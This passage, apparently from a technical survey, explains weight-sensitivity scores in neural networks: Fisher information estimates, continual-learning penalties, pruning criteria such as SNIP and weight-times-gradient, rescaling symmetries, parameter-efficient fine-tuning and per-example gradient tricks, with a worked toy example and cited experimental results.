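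The empirical Fisher matches the true Fisher if the model's predicted probabilities match the true ones and there is enough data relative to the model's capacity. Kunstner and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. Large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, and their empirical Fisher then approaches zero while the true Fisher does not. High accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement either. In one of Kunstner and colleagues' small classification examples, the two matched for a model with 73% accuracy but differed for models with at least 85%, because those models were built on wrong assumptions about the data. The empirical Fisher doesn't save time, since estimating the true Fisher with a sampled label also takes one backward pass.

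Random signs can also estimate the true Fisher information. *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* (Sun, 2025) multiplies each label's log-probability by the square root of its probability and by a random sign, adds these up over a batch, and runs one backward pass. The squared gradient equals the Fisher information on average, and its standard deviation is at most √2 times the true value. Sun proves that estimates made by sampling labels have no such limit without assumptions about the inputs.

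He then compared the estimates with exact values on six classification tasks involving text, images and speech, using 8,192 inputs for each. The average relative error with random signs was between 11% and 22%. The empirical Fisher did nearly as well on the two image tasks, with an error of 17%, but its error was 115% on a sentiment task and more than 50 times the true value on two other tasks. The two methods took about the same time. Weights whose true value is tiny can dominate an average of relative errors, so these figures don't show how inaccurately the empirical Fisher would rank the weights.

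The consequences for continual learning are milder. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, ran Elastic Weight Consolidation with five versions of the Fisher information. One test, Split CIFAR-10, divides a set of small photographs into five tasks of two categories each. For each version, the table gives total training time and average accuracy over 30 runs at the best penalty strength.

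| Version of the Fisher information | Accuracy | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all training examples | 84.91% (± 0.65) | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.57% (± 0.72) | 668 |
| One sampled label per example | 83.77% (± 0.72) | 817 |
| Dataset label | 83.28% (± 0.77) | 817 |
| Dataset labels, squared after summing over a batch | 83.38% (± 0.66) | 667 |
| No protection | 69.53% (± 1.34) | 627 |

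Van de Ven recommends the exact version and, when computing time is short, using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula. But the versions differ much less from each other than from having no protection, and the exact version's lead over dataset labels is only about one and a half times its statistical uncertainty. The exact version also took unusually little computing time because each task had only two categories. On an easier test with handwritten digits, all versions reached about 99%, but their best penalty strengths differed by orders of magnitude. Someone who copies a penalty strength from a paper that computed the Fisher information differently may get poor results and blame the method.

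### Why the gradient of the loss vanishes

The loss is already a single number that every training program differentiates, but its average gradient is a poor sensitivity score for a trained network. That average is close to zero even if the network still gets individual examples wrong.

Suppose the three-weight network has two training examples, both with x = 2, one labelled 0 and the other 2. With squared error, the best possible output is 1, which the network already gives. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is twice the error times the slope of f. For w1 this is 12 on the example labelled 0 and −12 on the one labelled 2, which average to zero. The slopes for w2 (2 and −2) and w3 (4 and −4) also average to zero. A score based on the average gradient would therefore be zero for every weight, as if none of them mattered.

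The single-example gradients are still nonzero, and their average sizes, 12, 2 and 4, have the same proportions as the slopes of f. Kunstner and colleagues show that, in general, the average squared gradient is the variance of the single-example gradients plus the square of the average gradient. At a minimum of the loss, the average gradient is zero, so the average squared gradient equals the variance, which is 144 for w1.

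Squaring each example's gradient before averaging doesn't help if the network fits every example. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for weight i on one example is Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)Jₖᵢ, where yₖ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. As the prediction errors pₖ − yₖ shrink, so does the gradient on each example, however strongly the outputs respond to the weight. The empirical Fisher, which averages the squared gradients, therefore becomes small in a network that has learned its training data.

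Scores based on the outputs use Jₖᵢ without multiplying by the error. Tartaglione and colleagues show that, for cross-entropy, the magnitude of the loss gradient on an example is at most the sum of the magnitudes of the output gradients. A large loss gradient therefore means that the outputs are sensitive to the weight, but a small one doesn't show that they are insensitive, and nearly all loss gradients are small after training.

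Zenke and colleagues avoided the problem differently with Synaptic Intelligence, which collects its scores during training, while the loss is still falling. At every step, the gradient of a weight times the change in that weight estimates how much the weight contributed to the fall in the loss. The method adds up these contributions over all of training and divides the total by the square of the distance the weight moved, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. The same spring-like penalty then protects the weights with high scores.

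### Two scores that approximate the square root of the Fisher information

Elastic Weight Consolidation, Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses start from quite different ideas. Benzing argues that Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses both approximate the square root of the Fisher information.

Benzing first points out an error in how Synaptic Intelligence estimates each weight's contribution to the fall in the loss. Training computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, so the gradient is g + σ, where g is the gradient on the whole training set and σ is noise. If each weight moves by exactly this amount, its true contribution is g(g + σ), which averages to g². But Synaptic Intelligence uses the same batch to measure the gradient and to change the weight, so it records (g + σ)², which averages to g² plus the average of σ². Zenke and colleagues had noted that noise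 would inflate the scores. Benzing measured the inflation and found that it was five to six times larger than the quantity the method was meant to estimate.

The inflated part is informative. Most training uses Adam, an algorithm that keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's changes by √v. With Adam, each step adds about (g + σ)²/√v to the score. Over training, the sum of the squared gradients is roughly proportional to v, so the total score is roughly proportional to v/√v = √v. Since v roughly approximates the Fisher information, Synaptic Intelligence approximates its square root.

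The argument for Memory Aware Synapses applies to the version that uses probabilities, and it assumes a confident classifier. If one category has nearly all the probability, it dominates the sum in the slope of the squared length, and the score becomes roughly proportional to the average size of the gradient of log p. The Fisher information is the average square of the same gradient. If the gradients are normally distributed around zero, their average size is about 0.8 times the square root of their average square, so the score is roughly proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. In the earlier example with two equal outputs, where the classifier is not confident, the Fisher information is 25 but the score is 0 with either logits or probabilities.

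Benzing tested both arguments on two benchmarks. Permuted MNIST has ten tasks, each using images of handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Split CIFAR has six tasks, each with ten categories of small photographs. The table gives the average accuracy over all tasks after training on the last one.

| Score | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic Intelligence | 97.2% | 74.4% |
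| Synaptic Intelligence, only the part due to noise | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| Synaptic Intelligence, without the part due to noise | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| √v | 97.3% | 74.1% |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 97.3% | 73.7% |
| Average size of the gradient of log p | 97.4% | 73.4% |
| Square root of the Fisher information | 97.1% | 73.5% |
| Fisher information (Elastic Weight Consolidation) | 97.1% | 73.1% |

To remove the noise part, Benzing measured the gradient on a second, independent batch. The corrected method estimated each weight's contribution to the fall in the loss more accurately but performed worse. The noise part alone should be meaningless according to the original idea behind the method, but it performed as well as the full score or slightly better.

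Correlations between two scores are better evidence that they are the same than similar accuracies are, since nearly all of these methods have accuracies within about two points of each other. Memory Aware Synapses had a correlation of about 0.9 with the square root of the Fisher information on Permuted MNIST and close to 1 on Split CIFAR. Synaptic Intelligence had a correlation of nearly 1 with √v on Permuted MNIST and about 0.9 on the first task of Split CIFAR. The correlation dropped on the later CIFAR tasks, and Benzing traced the drop to the strong penalty interfering with the gradients. When he weakened the penalty, the correlation rose again.

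From this account, he also correctly predicted that Synaptic Intelligence would do worse with larger batches, because they contain less noise. With batches of 2,048 examples, its accuracy on Split CIFAR fell from 74.4% to 70.0%, while a version of √v that corrects for batch size stayed at 74.4%.

The scores carry information about the weights. On Permuted MNIST, protecting every weight equally gave only about 88% accuracy, and scoring weights by their size gave less than 95%. But Benzing has no firm theoretical reason for preferring the square root to the Fisher information, and the two performed almost equally well in his experiments. The choice doesn't affect the ranking of weights, because taking a square root preserves their order. It only affects how strongly a penalty protects the top weights relative to the rest.

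Adam computes v anyway, so a score based on it requires no extra backward passes. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, used v in place of the empirical Fisher in six settings, including continual learning, pruning and model merging. V performed about as well in all of them and better than baselines that use no Fisher information. In the slowest setting, computing the empirical Fisher took more than 14 hours, while loading v took less than a second. In continual learning, v had to be rescaled because the scale of the scores sets the strength of the penalty. On a version of Split CIFAR with ten tasks, v reached 75.3% with rescaling and 61.5% without it, compared with 76.0% for the empirical Fisher. Using v also requires the training program's saved state, which developers seldom publish with their models.

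## Nudging, deleting or training a weight: three different scores

A slope predicts an effect only when it multiplies a change, and so far the change has mostly been a small nudge of the same size for every weight. For one weight with value θ and gradient g, the first-order approximation is

change in f ≈ g·δ

Putting a different change δ into this formula gives a different score. The table lists the scores for the three-weight network at x = 2, where the weights are 0.5, 3 and −1 and the gradients are 6, 1 and 2.

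| Change to the weight | δ | Predicted change in f | Score | w1 | w2 | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a small amount ε | ε | εg | size of g | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Change by a small fraction ε of its value | εθ | εθg | size of θg | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Delete | −θ | −θg | size of θg | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Take one gradient step with learning rate η | ηg | ηg² | g² | 36 | 1 | 4 |

The constants ε and η are the same for every weight, so they don't affect the ranking. Deleting a weight gives the same score as a small proportional change because deletion is a proportional change of −100%.

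Deleting each of the three weights in turn changes f by −3, −3 and +2, and the formula −θg gives the same three numbers. The other two scores rank w2 last, although deleting it changes f by the same amount as deleting w1. The formula is exact here because f changes linearly as each weight shrinks to zero. If the ReLU's input were instead w1·x − 0.5, deleting w1 would change f by −1.5, but the formula would still give −3, because the ReLU switches off when w1 is only halfway to zero.

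The last row describes a step of gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its slope. (Training lowers a loss, while the step in the table raises f, but the arithmetic is the same.) With η = 0.01, w1 moves by 0.06 and raises f by 0.36, while w2 moves by 0.01 and raises f by 0.01. The change in f is proportional to the square of the slope, because a weight with a steeper slope moves further and each unit of movement has more effect.

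For a single gradient, g² ranks the weights in the same order as the size of g. After averaging over inputs, the two rankings can differ, because squaring favours weights that have large gradients on a few inputs. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 3 on each of ten inputs, and another has a gradient of 10 on one input and 0 on the rest. The average size of the gradient is 3 for the first weight and 1 for the second, but the average square is 9 for the first and 10 for the second.

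### Rescaling a neuron

ReLU has the property that ReLU(10u) = 10·ReLU(u). Multiplying w1 by 10 and dividing w2 by 10 therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. The gradients do change:

| | w1 | w2 | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, before → after | 0.5 → 5 | 3 → 0.3 | −1 → −1 |
| Gradient | 6 → 0.6 | 1 → 10 | 2 → 2 |
| Squared gradient | 36 → 0.36 | 1 → 100 | 4 → 4 |
| Size of weight times gradient | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |

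The ranking by gradient was w1, w3, w2 and is now w2, w3, w1. The ranking by weight size also reverses. The product of weight and gradient stays the same because a weight that becomes ten times larger gets a gradient ten times smaller. Deleting w1 changes f by −3 in both versions, so a score meant to predict the effect of deleting a weight should not depend on the scaling.

The same operation works for any hidden neuron in a ReLU network. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines it as multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by that factor. Each neuron can have its own factor, so infinitely many settings of the weights compute the same function. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves a related result for scores of whole neurons. If neurons are ranked by the variance of their activations, rescaling can put them in any order,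 provided the variances aren't zero. Multiplying each variance by the squared length of the neuron's outgoing weights gives a ranking that rescaling doesn't change.

Most large language models don't use plain ReLU, but they have similar symmetries. Attention compares tokens by multiplying the query matrix's output with the key matrix's output. Multiplying all the query weights by 10 and dividing all the key weights by 10 leaves standard attention unchanged, but it makes the query gradients ten times smaller and the key gradients ten times larger.

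A ranking by raw gradient therefore depends partly on how the network divides a function between its weights. The ranking is still meaningful for training, because gradient descent operates on the weights as they are. In the rescaled network, where g² = 100, a step with η = 0.01 changes w2 by 0.1 and raises f by ηg² = 1. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore train quite differently. But a large gradient norm in some layer is weak evidence that the layer contributes more to the output, because a rescaled copy of the network could have its largest norm in another layer.

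Weight size has the same defect, and Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) measured its effect in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They then removed between 10% and 80% of its weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and trained again. When they randomly rescaled the neurons before pruning, ranking by size led them to remove different weights, and accuracy fell sharply.

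The paper's own score doesn't change under rescaling. For each weight, it takes every route from input to output that uses that weight, multiplies the weights along the route, and adds up the sizes of these products. The three-weight network has one route with a product of 0.5 · 3 = 1.5 and another with a product of size 1, so the scores are 1.5, 1.5 and 1. These are half of 3, 3 and 2 because the method ignores the input, which is 2. One backward pass computes the scores for a whole network, since each is again a weight times a gradient, here the gradient of the sum over all routes. On the original, unscaled ResNet-18, ranking weights by this score worked as well as ranking them by size but no better, so the benefit is protection against arbitrary rescaling. The theory doesn't cover attention.

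Gonon and colleagues classify deletion scores based on the slopes and curvature of the loss as invariant in theory but not in practice. The plain product of weight and gradient is invariant apart from rounding, but methods that add approximate curvature terms may not be.

### Gates and the deletion score

Deletion scores usually treat deletion as a continuous change. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) multiplies each weight w by a gate c, which is 1 to keep the connection and 0 to remove it. The exact effect of removing a connection is the difference in loss between c = 1 and c = 0, but computing it takes a separate run for every weight. *SNIP* approximates this difference with the slope of the loss with respect to c at c = 1. The loss depends on c only through the product c·w, so by the chain rule this slope is w times the gradient of the loss with respect to w. In the three-weight network,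 putting a gate on w1 gives f = 3c − 2, whose slope is 3.

SNIP takes the absolute value of each slope, divides it by the sum of these values over all weights, and keeps the weights with the highest scores. The division makes the scores add up to 1 without changing their ranking. Lee and colleagues apply the method to a network with random weights, using a single batch of 100 or 128 labelled examples, and then train the remaining weights as usual. The loss gradient is usable here because an untrained network is far from a minimum of its loss.

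| Network and task | Weights removed | Error of full network | Error of pruned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, handwritten digits | 95% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| LeNet-300-100, handwritten digits | 98% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| VGG-like, small photographs | 97% | 8.26% | 8.00% |
| WRN-16-8, small photographs | 95% | 6.21% | 6.63% |
| AlexNet-s, small photographs | 90% | 14.12% | 14.99% |
| GRU-s, digits read row by row | 95% | 1.87% | 2.41% |

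Lee and colleagues also found that when the batch contained only images of one digit, the surviving first-layer weights were mostly attached to the pixels where that digit appears. This is reassuring, although a score that multiplies by the input activation would be expected to drop connections from pixels that are always blank.

The SNIP paper describes the gate as a way of measuring a connection independently of its weight, but the resulting score contains the weight as a factor. The paper's own experiment with different random starting weights shows this dependence. For GRU-s, a small recurrent network, the error was about 48% when the scores were computed with starting weights of a fixed spread, and 1.8% when the spread was adjusted to the size of each layer. The starting weights used for training were drawn in the same way in both cases, so the difference came from the scores. On the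 LeNet networks, the same change made almost no difference.

The idea of a gate is about thirty years older than SNIP. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky put gates on whole neurons and defined a neuron's relevance as the error without it minus the error with it. To avoid running the network once per neuron, they took the derivative of the error at a gate value of 1 and explicitly assumed that the slope stays the same down to 0. Every later use of the product as a deletion score depends on this assumption. They also suggested gating single connections and reported that Yann Le Cun had independently developed a similar procedure for them.

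In one test, a network had four inputs, A to D, but needed only A. The measured relevance of A was 5.36, and the estimate was 0.46. The estimates for the other inputs were all close to zero, so the method identified the right input but greatly underestimated its relevance.

In another test, one hidden neuron handled a rule covering fifteen cases, and another handled the single exception. With the squared error, the estimated relevance was 0.029 for the rule neuron and 0.033 for the exception neuron, even though the rule neuron mattered more. The network had learned the fifteen cases so well that their gradients had nearly vanished. Mozer and Smolensky switched to the absolute error, whose slope doesn't shrink as the error does, and got 1.49 for the rule neuron and 0.17 for the exception neuron.

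Skeletonization and SNIP treat signs differently. In Skeletonization, Mozer and Smolensky remove the neuron with the lowest signed score, so a neuron whose removal would reduce the error goes first. In SNIP, Lee and colleagues ignore the sign, arguing that a connection with a large effect in either direction is worth keeping because training can still adjust it. Molchanov and colleagues also ignore the sign, by squaring the product. In *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) treat all three scores as members of one family and prove two facts about the signed product.

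The first fact is that, with ReLU and similar functions, the scores of the weights and bias that feed a neuron add up to the same total as the scores of its outgoing weights. This is why w1 and w2 tie at 3. The second is that every set of weights that completely separates the input from the output, such as a whole layer in a simple network without biases, has the same total score. In the toy network, w1 and w3 form one such set and w2 and w3 another, and the signed products in each add up to 3 − 2 = 1, which is f.

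If every layer has the same total score, a layer with more weights must have a lower average score. Tanaka and colleagues found that SNIP's scores follow this pattern closely, even though taking absolute values breaks the exact law. A single ranking of the whole network then removes weights mainly from the largest layer. At high enough compression it removes the entire layer, which cuts the network in two and makes it untrainable, even though the deletion score rated each of those weights as unimportant individually.

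In one test, the deletion score, weight times gradient, was better at choosing what to delete than gradient alone or weight size. Yvinec, Dapogny and Bailly (2023), in *SAFER*, removed 20% of the neurons from a small image classifier, ResNet-8, without retraining it. They compared ten criteria for choosing neurons within a layer, and tried each with ten ways of dividing the removals between layers. Averaged over those ten ways, accuracy was 61% with weight times gradient, 42% with gradient alone and 30% with weight size.

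The ranking changed when the same criteria determined how much to remove from each layer. Gradient alone then averaged 63%, compared with 50% for the product and 46% for size. Yvinec and colleagues also simulated hardware faults that flip random bits in a larger classifier, ResNet-50, and used the scores to choose which layers to double-check. Gradient alone did worst. They attribute this to the size of the changes, since a flipped bit can alter a number enormously and a gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

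They also trained a thousand small transformers, the type of network behind language models, and used each criterion to rank the layers by sensitivity. When they zeroed random weights, the rankings by gradient, size and the product were fully correct in 0% of cases, and those by the best criterion were fully correct in 22%. This is a demanding test, but on plain networks without shortcuts between layers, gradient and the product each gave the full order correctly 76% of the time.

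### Choosing weights to train

Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a new task by training it further. Training only a small share of the weights saves storage, because each new task needs just a small file of changes. *Sensitivity-Aware Visual Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2023) uses g² to choose which weights to train.

One definition of a weight's sensitivity is the fall in loss from tuning that weight alone to its best value, with all others frozen. Measuring this directly would take a separate training run for every weight, but two approximations avoid that. The first estimates the fall in loss as −gδ, where g is the loss gradient for that weight and δ is the change in the weight. The second replaces the full tuning with a single step of gradient descent, δ = −ηg. The estimate is then ηg², and since the learning rate η is the same for every weight, g² is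 enough to rank them.

The second approximation can change the scores considerably. Suppose the three-weight network outputs 1 when the correct output is 4, and the loss is the squared error, so the loss is 9. Tuning any one weight can bring the output to 4, by setting w1 to 1, w2 to 6 or w3 to 0.5. All three weights therefore have a sensitivity of 9 by the original definition, but their one-step scores are in the ratio 36 : 1 : 4. The original definition is also unaffected by rescaling, since tuning a rescaled weight reaches the same functions, whereas the one-step version depends on the scaling. Real fine-tuning moves many weights together and stops after a limited number of steps, so how quickly a weight starts to reduce the loss may still be the more useful quantity, though that is an empirical question.

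The calculation also differs slightly from the derivation. A gradient step on the average loss lowers it by an amount proportional to the square of the average gradient. He and colleagues' algorithm instead squares each example's gradient and adds up the squares, which amounts to the empirical Fisher computed on the new task. A weight with gradients of 12 on one example and −12 on another therefore gets a high score, although a step on the average gradient would not move it. Their training also uses AdamW, a variant of Adam, whose first step is about the same length for every weight, so the matching one-step score would be the absolute value of the average gradient.

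The method takes only 5.5 seconds on one graphics processor to score a ViT-B/16, an image model with about 86 million weights, using 400 images. The main experiments used 800 images, but accuracy was 76.4% with either 400 or 800 and 76.3% with 240.

After scoring, He and colleagues train the top weights individually, up to a chosen budget. If a weight matrix contains many top weights, they instead use a method that adjusts the matrix's whole output, such as LoRA or an adapter. LoRA trains two small matrices and adds their product to the frozen one. An adapter is a small trainable module placed after the frozen matrix. The table gives average accuracy on VTAB-1k, a set of 19 image-classification tasks with 1,000 labelled images each.

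| What is trained | Share of weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 69.0% |
| Adapters in fixed places, small | 0.23% | 73.9% |
| Adapters in fixed places, large | 0.71% | 74.0% |
| LoRA in fixed places | 0.69% | 75.0% |
| Only individual weights with the highest scores | 0.34% | 75.3% |
| Only adapters on the highest-scoring matrices | 0.29% | 75.5% |
| Both combined | 0.30% | 75.8% |
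| Both combined, larger budget | 0.44% | 76.4% |

Placement seems to account for the gain, since tripling the size of adapters in fixed places added only 0.1 points. When He and colleagues used the scores only to decide where to put an existing method's trainable parts, accuracy rose by 0.8 points for LoRA and 1.6 for adapters. The largest gains came with a version of the model pretrained on unlabelled images. On that version, accuracy was 42.9% for LoRA in fixed places, 69.6% for training everything, and 75.3% for the combined method with LoRA.

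These comparisons are with methods that train the same places for every task, so they show that choosing places by task helps, but they don't test whether g² chooses better than weight times gradient would. He and colleagues observe that the query and key matrices contain the fewest high-scoring weights, and suggest that the model can reuse its comparisons between image patches on new tasks. This observation calls for caution because rescaling attention can raise the scores in one of the two matrices and lower them in the other without changing what the model does.

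Later methods apply similar scores to larger units. *Gradient-based Fine-Tuning through Pre-trained Model Regularization* (2025) adds up the squared gradients in each row of a weight matrix and trains whole rows, because scattered single weights are awkward for hardware. *AdaGradSelect* (2025) picks whole blocks of layers in small language models by the size of their gradients. Grouped scores still depend on scaling. In the toy network, the squared gradients of w1 and w2 add up to 37 before rescaling and 100.36 after. *Sensitivity-LoRA* (2025) uses second derivatives of the loss to set the size of LoRA's small matrices at each place in the network, which partly accounts for the curvature that g² leaves out. *One Algorithm, Two Goals* (2026) uses scores to choose training data as well as weights.

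*Leave it to the Specialist* (2025) fine-tunes language models that have already had most of their weights deleted, and changes which weights remain during training. When it deletes weights to return to the intended number, it ranks them by the absolute value of weight times gradient, which consistently gave better results than ranking by weight size. The score fits because this step deletes weights, even though the overall procedure is fine-tuning.

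### Weight-Adjusted Gradients in language models

Datta and colleagues, who ran the LLaMA3.2-3B deletions described earlier, rename the product the Weight-Adjusted Gradient (WAG) and define it as −θg, where g is the gradient of the loss. Shrinking a weight slightly would raise the loss if its WAG is positive and lower the loss if its WAG is negative. Three theorems published in July 2026 explain what the score measures.

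The first theorem states that θg is the slope of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the weight's size. Adding 0.01 to the logarithm multiplies the weight by about 1.01, so this is a slope for proportional changes. The second theorem states that if each weight i changes by a fraction εᵢ of its value, the loss changes by −Σᵢ εᵢWAGᵢ, with an error of order Σᵢ εᵢ². The third theorem states that, among all sets of proportional changes with the same overall size √(Σᵢ εᵢ²), the loss rises most, to first order, when every εᵢ is proportional to −WAGᵢ. The weights whose scores are largest in magnitude therefore change by the largest fractions.

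For the experiments, they ranked all the weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices of LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B. The tasks were writing code (HumanEval and a stricter version, HumanEval+), school mathematics (GSM8K) and common-sense questions (HellaSwag). For each task, they computed the gradients on its evaluation data, then set up to about two in every million weights to zero. They tried removing the weights with the lowest WAG, the highest WAG and the largest absolute WAG. As baselines, they made the same three selections using gradients alone and weights alone.

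The other two models collapsed much as LLaMA3.2-3B did after about 1,500 deletions. After 8,000 deletions in Qwen3-4B, two of the WAG selections made the model answer a question about four siblings sharing $20 by repeating a single word or digit. Deleting the weights with the lowest WAG left it fluent, but it divided the money by three. The model still answered correctly with each of the six baseline selections. Most of the selected weights were in the last layers, but even the most affected layer of Gemma3-12B had only 6,665 of them out of 224 million.

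The experiments show that the score finds sets of weights whose deletion is very damaging, but the theorems don't explain why, because they apply to small fractional changes εᵢ and deletion means εᵢ = −1. With 1,500 deletions, Σᵢ εᵢ² is 1,500, so the error term in the second theorem gives no useful limit. The first-order sum also leaves out interactions between the deleted weights.

The signs are a bigger problem. If the formula held for deletions, the change in loss would be the sum of the deleted weights' WAG scores, so deleting the weights with the highest scores would raise the loss and deleting those with the lowest scores, which are negative, would lower it. Deleting either group caused rapid collapse. Datta and colleagues measured correct answers rather than loss, but a model that writes empty code comments instead of a program is very unlikely to have a lower loss.

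The three-weight network can reproduce this. Suppose the correct output is 0.9 and the network gives 1, so the squared error is 0.01. The gradient of the loss with respect to w1 is 2 · 0.1 · 6 = 1.2, and its WAG is −0.6. The formula predicts that deleting w1 will lower the loss by 0.6, which is impossible because the loss can't go below zero. Deleting w1 changes the output to −2 and raises the loss to 8.41. The product predicted deletions exactly when f was the output, but it fails on the loss of a network that is already nearly right, because that loss curves upwards on both sides. A large score can still pick out a weight with a large effect. Here, w1 and w2 tie for both the largest absolute WAG and the largest increase in loss when deleted.

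Datta and colleagues acknowledge that pruning research already uses the product of weight and gradient, but they describe its role there as auxiliary and call the relationship between weights and gradients unexplored. Yet Skeletonization uses the same signed product for neurons, and SNIP's entire criterion is the product's absolute value for single weights. The logarithm is also equivalent to the gate, since multiplying a weight by a gate slightly above 1 is the same as adding a little to the logarithm of its size. The paper's contributions are the scale of the finding in language models and the comparison of the product with gradients and weights separately.

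The paper also uses WAG for practical choices, such as which groups of weights to keep at full precision when storing the rest in 4 bits. The gains are modest. On coding tests, LLaMA3.2-3B solved 35.2% of problems with WAG, 34.8% with an established second-order score, 29.7% with weight size and 29.2% with random choice. For Gemma3-12B, all four figures were between 52% and 54%. Rounding changes a weight less than deletion does, so a first-order score has a better chance of working. But rounding moves large and small weights on the same grid by similar amounts, and for such a change the expansion gives the gradient alone, which the paper's comparison did not include.

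## From scores to a selected set of weights

Scoring a weight on a single input takes a multiplication or two. Choosing a set of weights also requires combining the scores from many inputs, often merging them into one score per neuron or layer, and then comparing layers. Each of these steps can change which weights are selected.

### Averaging over examples

Suppose a weight has a gradient of +5 on one example and −5 on another. The absolute value of the average gradient is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 5. Raising the weight by 0.01 would raise f by 0.05 on the first example and lower it by 0.05 on the second, so the sum of f over the two examples would stay the same even though f changes on each.

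The signed average is the right score when the quantity of interest is a total or an average. Changing a weight affects every example at once, and the effects on the average loss add up with their signs, which is why training uses the signed average. When the goal is to preserve what a network does on each individual input, only the sizes of the effects matter.

Lehman and colleagues compared two ways of combining gradients across saved inputs when they made random mutations smaller for sensitive weights. One took the absolute value of each output's gradient on each input before averaging, which required a separate forward and backward pass for every input. The other was quicker and summed the signed gradients over the inputs. It risked what they called "washout", where a weight that raises an output on some inputs and lowers it on others can look insensitive because its gradients cancel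 in the sum.

Lehman and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated robot navigating a maze, controlled by a network with 16 hidden layers and 1,266 weights. With absolute values, evolution solved the maze in all 20 runs. The signed sum did no better than mutations that ignored sensitivity, and the researchers suggest washout as the reason. The evidence is fairly thin, because the absolute version's lead over ordinary mutation was statistically significant after 60,000 trials but not at the end.

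The signed sum still worked in some tasks despite washout. With networks of 32, 64 and 101 layers, the largest with about a million weights, it solved the same maze in significantly more runs than ordinary mutation. It also helped networks learn to navigate from raw pixels. Lehman and colleagues ran only the versions that take less computation in the pixel tasks, so nobody knows how much better absolute values would have done there.

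Many programs do something in between. Molchanov and colleagues average the gradient within a small batch, multiply by the weight, square the result, and then average over batches. If a weight's gradient has mean μ and variance σ² over the examples, the square of its average over a random batch of B examples is, on average,

μ² + σ²/B

The batch size therefore affects the ranking. A weight whose gradient is +5 or −5 with equal probability has μ = 0 and σ² = 25, and a weight whose gradient is always 2 has μ = 2 and σ² = 0. Their scores are 25 and 4 with batches of one, but 2.5 and 4 with batches of ten, which reverses their order.

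Signed scores are a poor guide to which weights to delete, although a negative score seems to identify a weight whose removal would improve the network. Molchanov and colleagues tested the score from Optimal Brain Damage, which multiplies the squared weight by the curvature, on the filters of ResNet-18, an image classifier. When they squared the scores, the ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the measured effects of removing each filter. When they pruned by the signed scores, as the method prescribes, the network deteriorated quickly, because the filters they removed first had the most negative scores and also had large effects.

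GraSP, a method for pruning untrained networks, also uses signs. It estimates how deleting a weight would change the size of the loss gradient, and deletes the weights whose removal should increase that size the most. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) reversed this rule in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, keeping the weights GraSP would delete, and the networks reached the same accuracy after training. Deleting the weights with scores closest to zero gave higher accuracy than either rule.

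### Separating the examples in a batch

Averaging absolute values or squares requires the gradient on each example, but an ordinary backward pass over a batch returns only their sum. Dangel, Kunstner and Hennig (2019), in *BackPACK*, point out that the backward pass already contains everything needed for the separate gradients, but standard libraries add them up in the same matrix multiplication that produces them. Running the examples one at a time gives the correct gradients but is slow, because graphics processors do one large matrix multiplication much faster than many small ones.

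For a fully connected layer that each example passes through once, there is a shortcut. The gradient of weight Wᵢⱼ on one example is dᵢaⱼ, so its square is dᵢ² times aⱼ². Goodfellow used this for whole layers, and Dangel and colleagues apply it to single weights. The same reasoning works for absolute values:

```
A = input activations, one row per example
D = backward signals,  one row per example

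transpose(D)      @ A         # sum of the gradients (the usual result)
transpose(abs(D)) @ abs(A)    # sum of their absolute values
transpose(D * D)  @ (A * A)   # sum of their squares
```

If a weight has an input activation of 1 on two examples and backward signals of 5 and −5, the three lines give 0, 10 and 50. Each extra line takes as much computation as the layer's forward step, so a score takes about as much as four forward passes instead of three. The program never has to store a separate gradient matrix for each example.

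The shortcut requires that the examples in a batch don't affect each other. Batch normalisation, a common layer in image classifiers, breaks this rule because it rescales each activation using the average and spread over the whole batch. Dangel and colleagues exclude networks that use it.

The shortcut also fails when an example uses the same weight more than once, as happens in every language model. The gradient on a passage is then a sum over tokens, and the shortcut adds the squares of the terms instead of squaring their sum, in effect treating each token as a separate example. If a weight's contributions at two tokens are 5 and −5, its gradient on the passage is 0, but the shortcut gives 50. If they are 5 and 5, the squared gradient is 100, and the shortcut again gives 50. This score may still be useful, because it picks out weights whose contributions have opposite signs at different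 tokens.

*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) extends Goodfellow's method to repeated use. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can influence a model, and for that it needs the length of the gradient on each passage. For tokens s and t in the passage, the squared length for one layer is

Σₛ Σₜ (aₛ · aₜ)(dₛ · dₜ)

where the dots multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The calculation needs two tables with a row and a column for every token, and never builds the gradient itself. But it gives one number for the whole layer and none for the individual weights.

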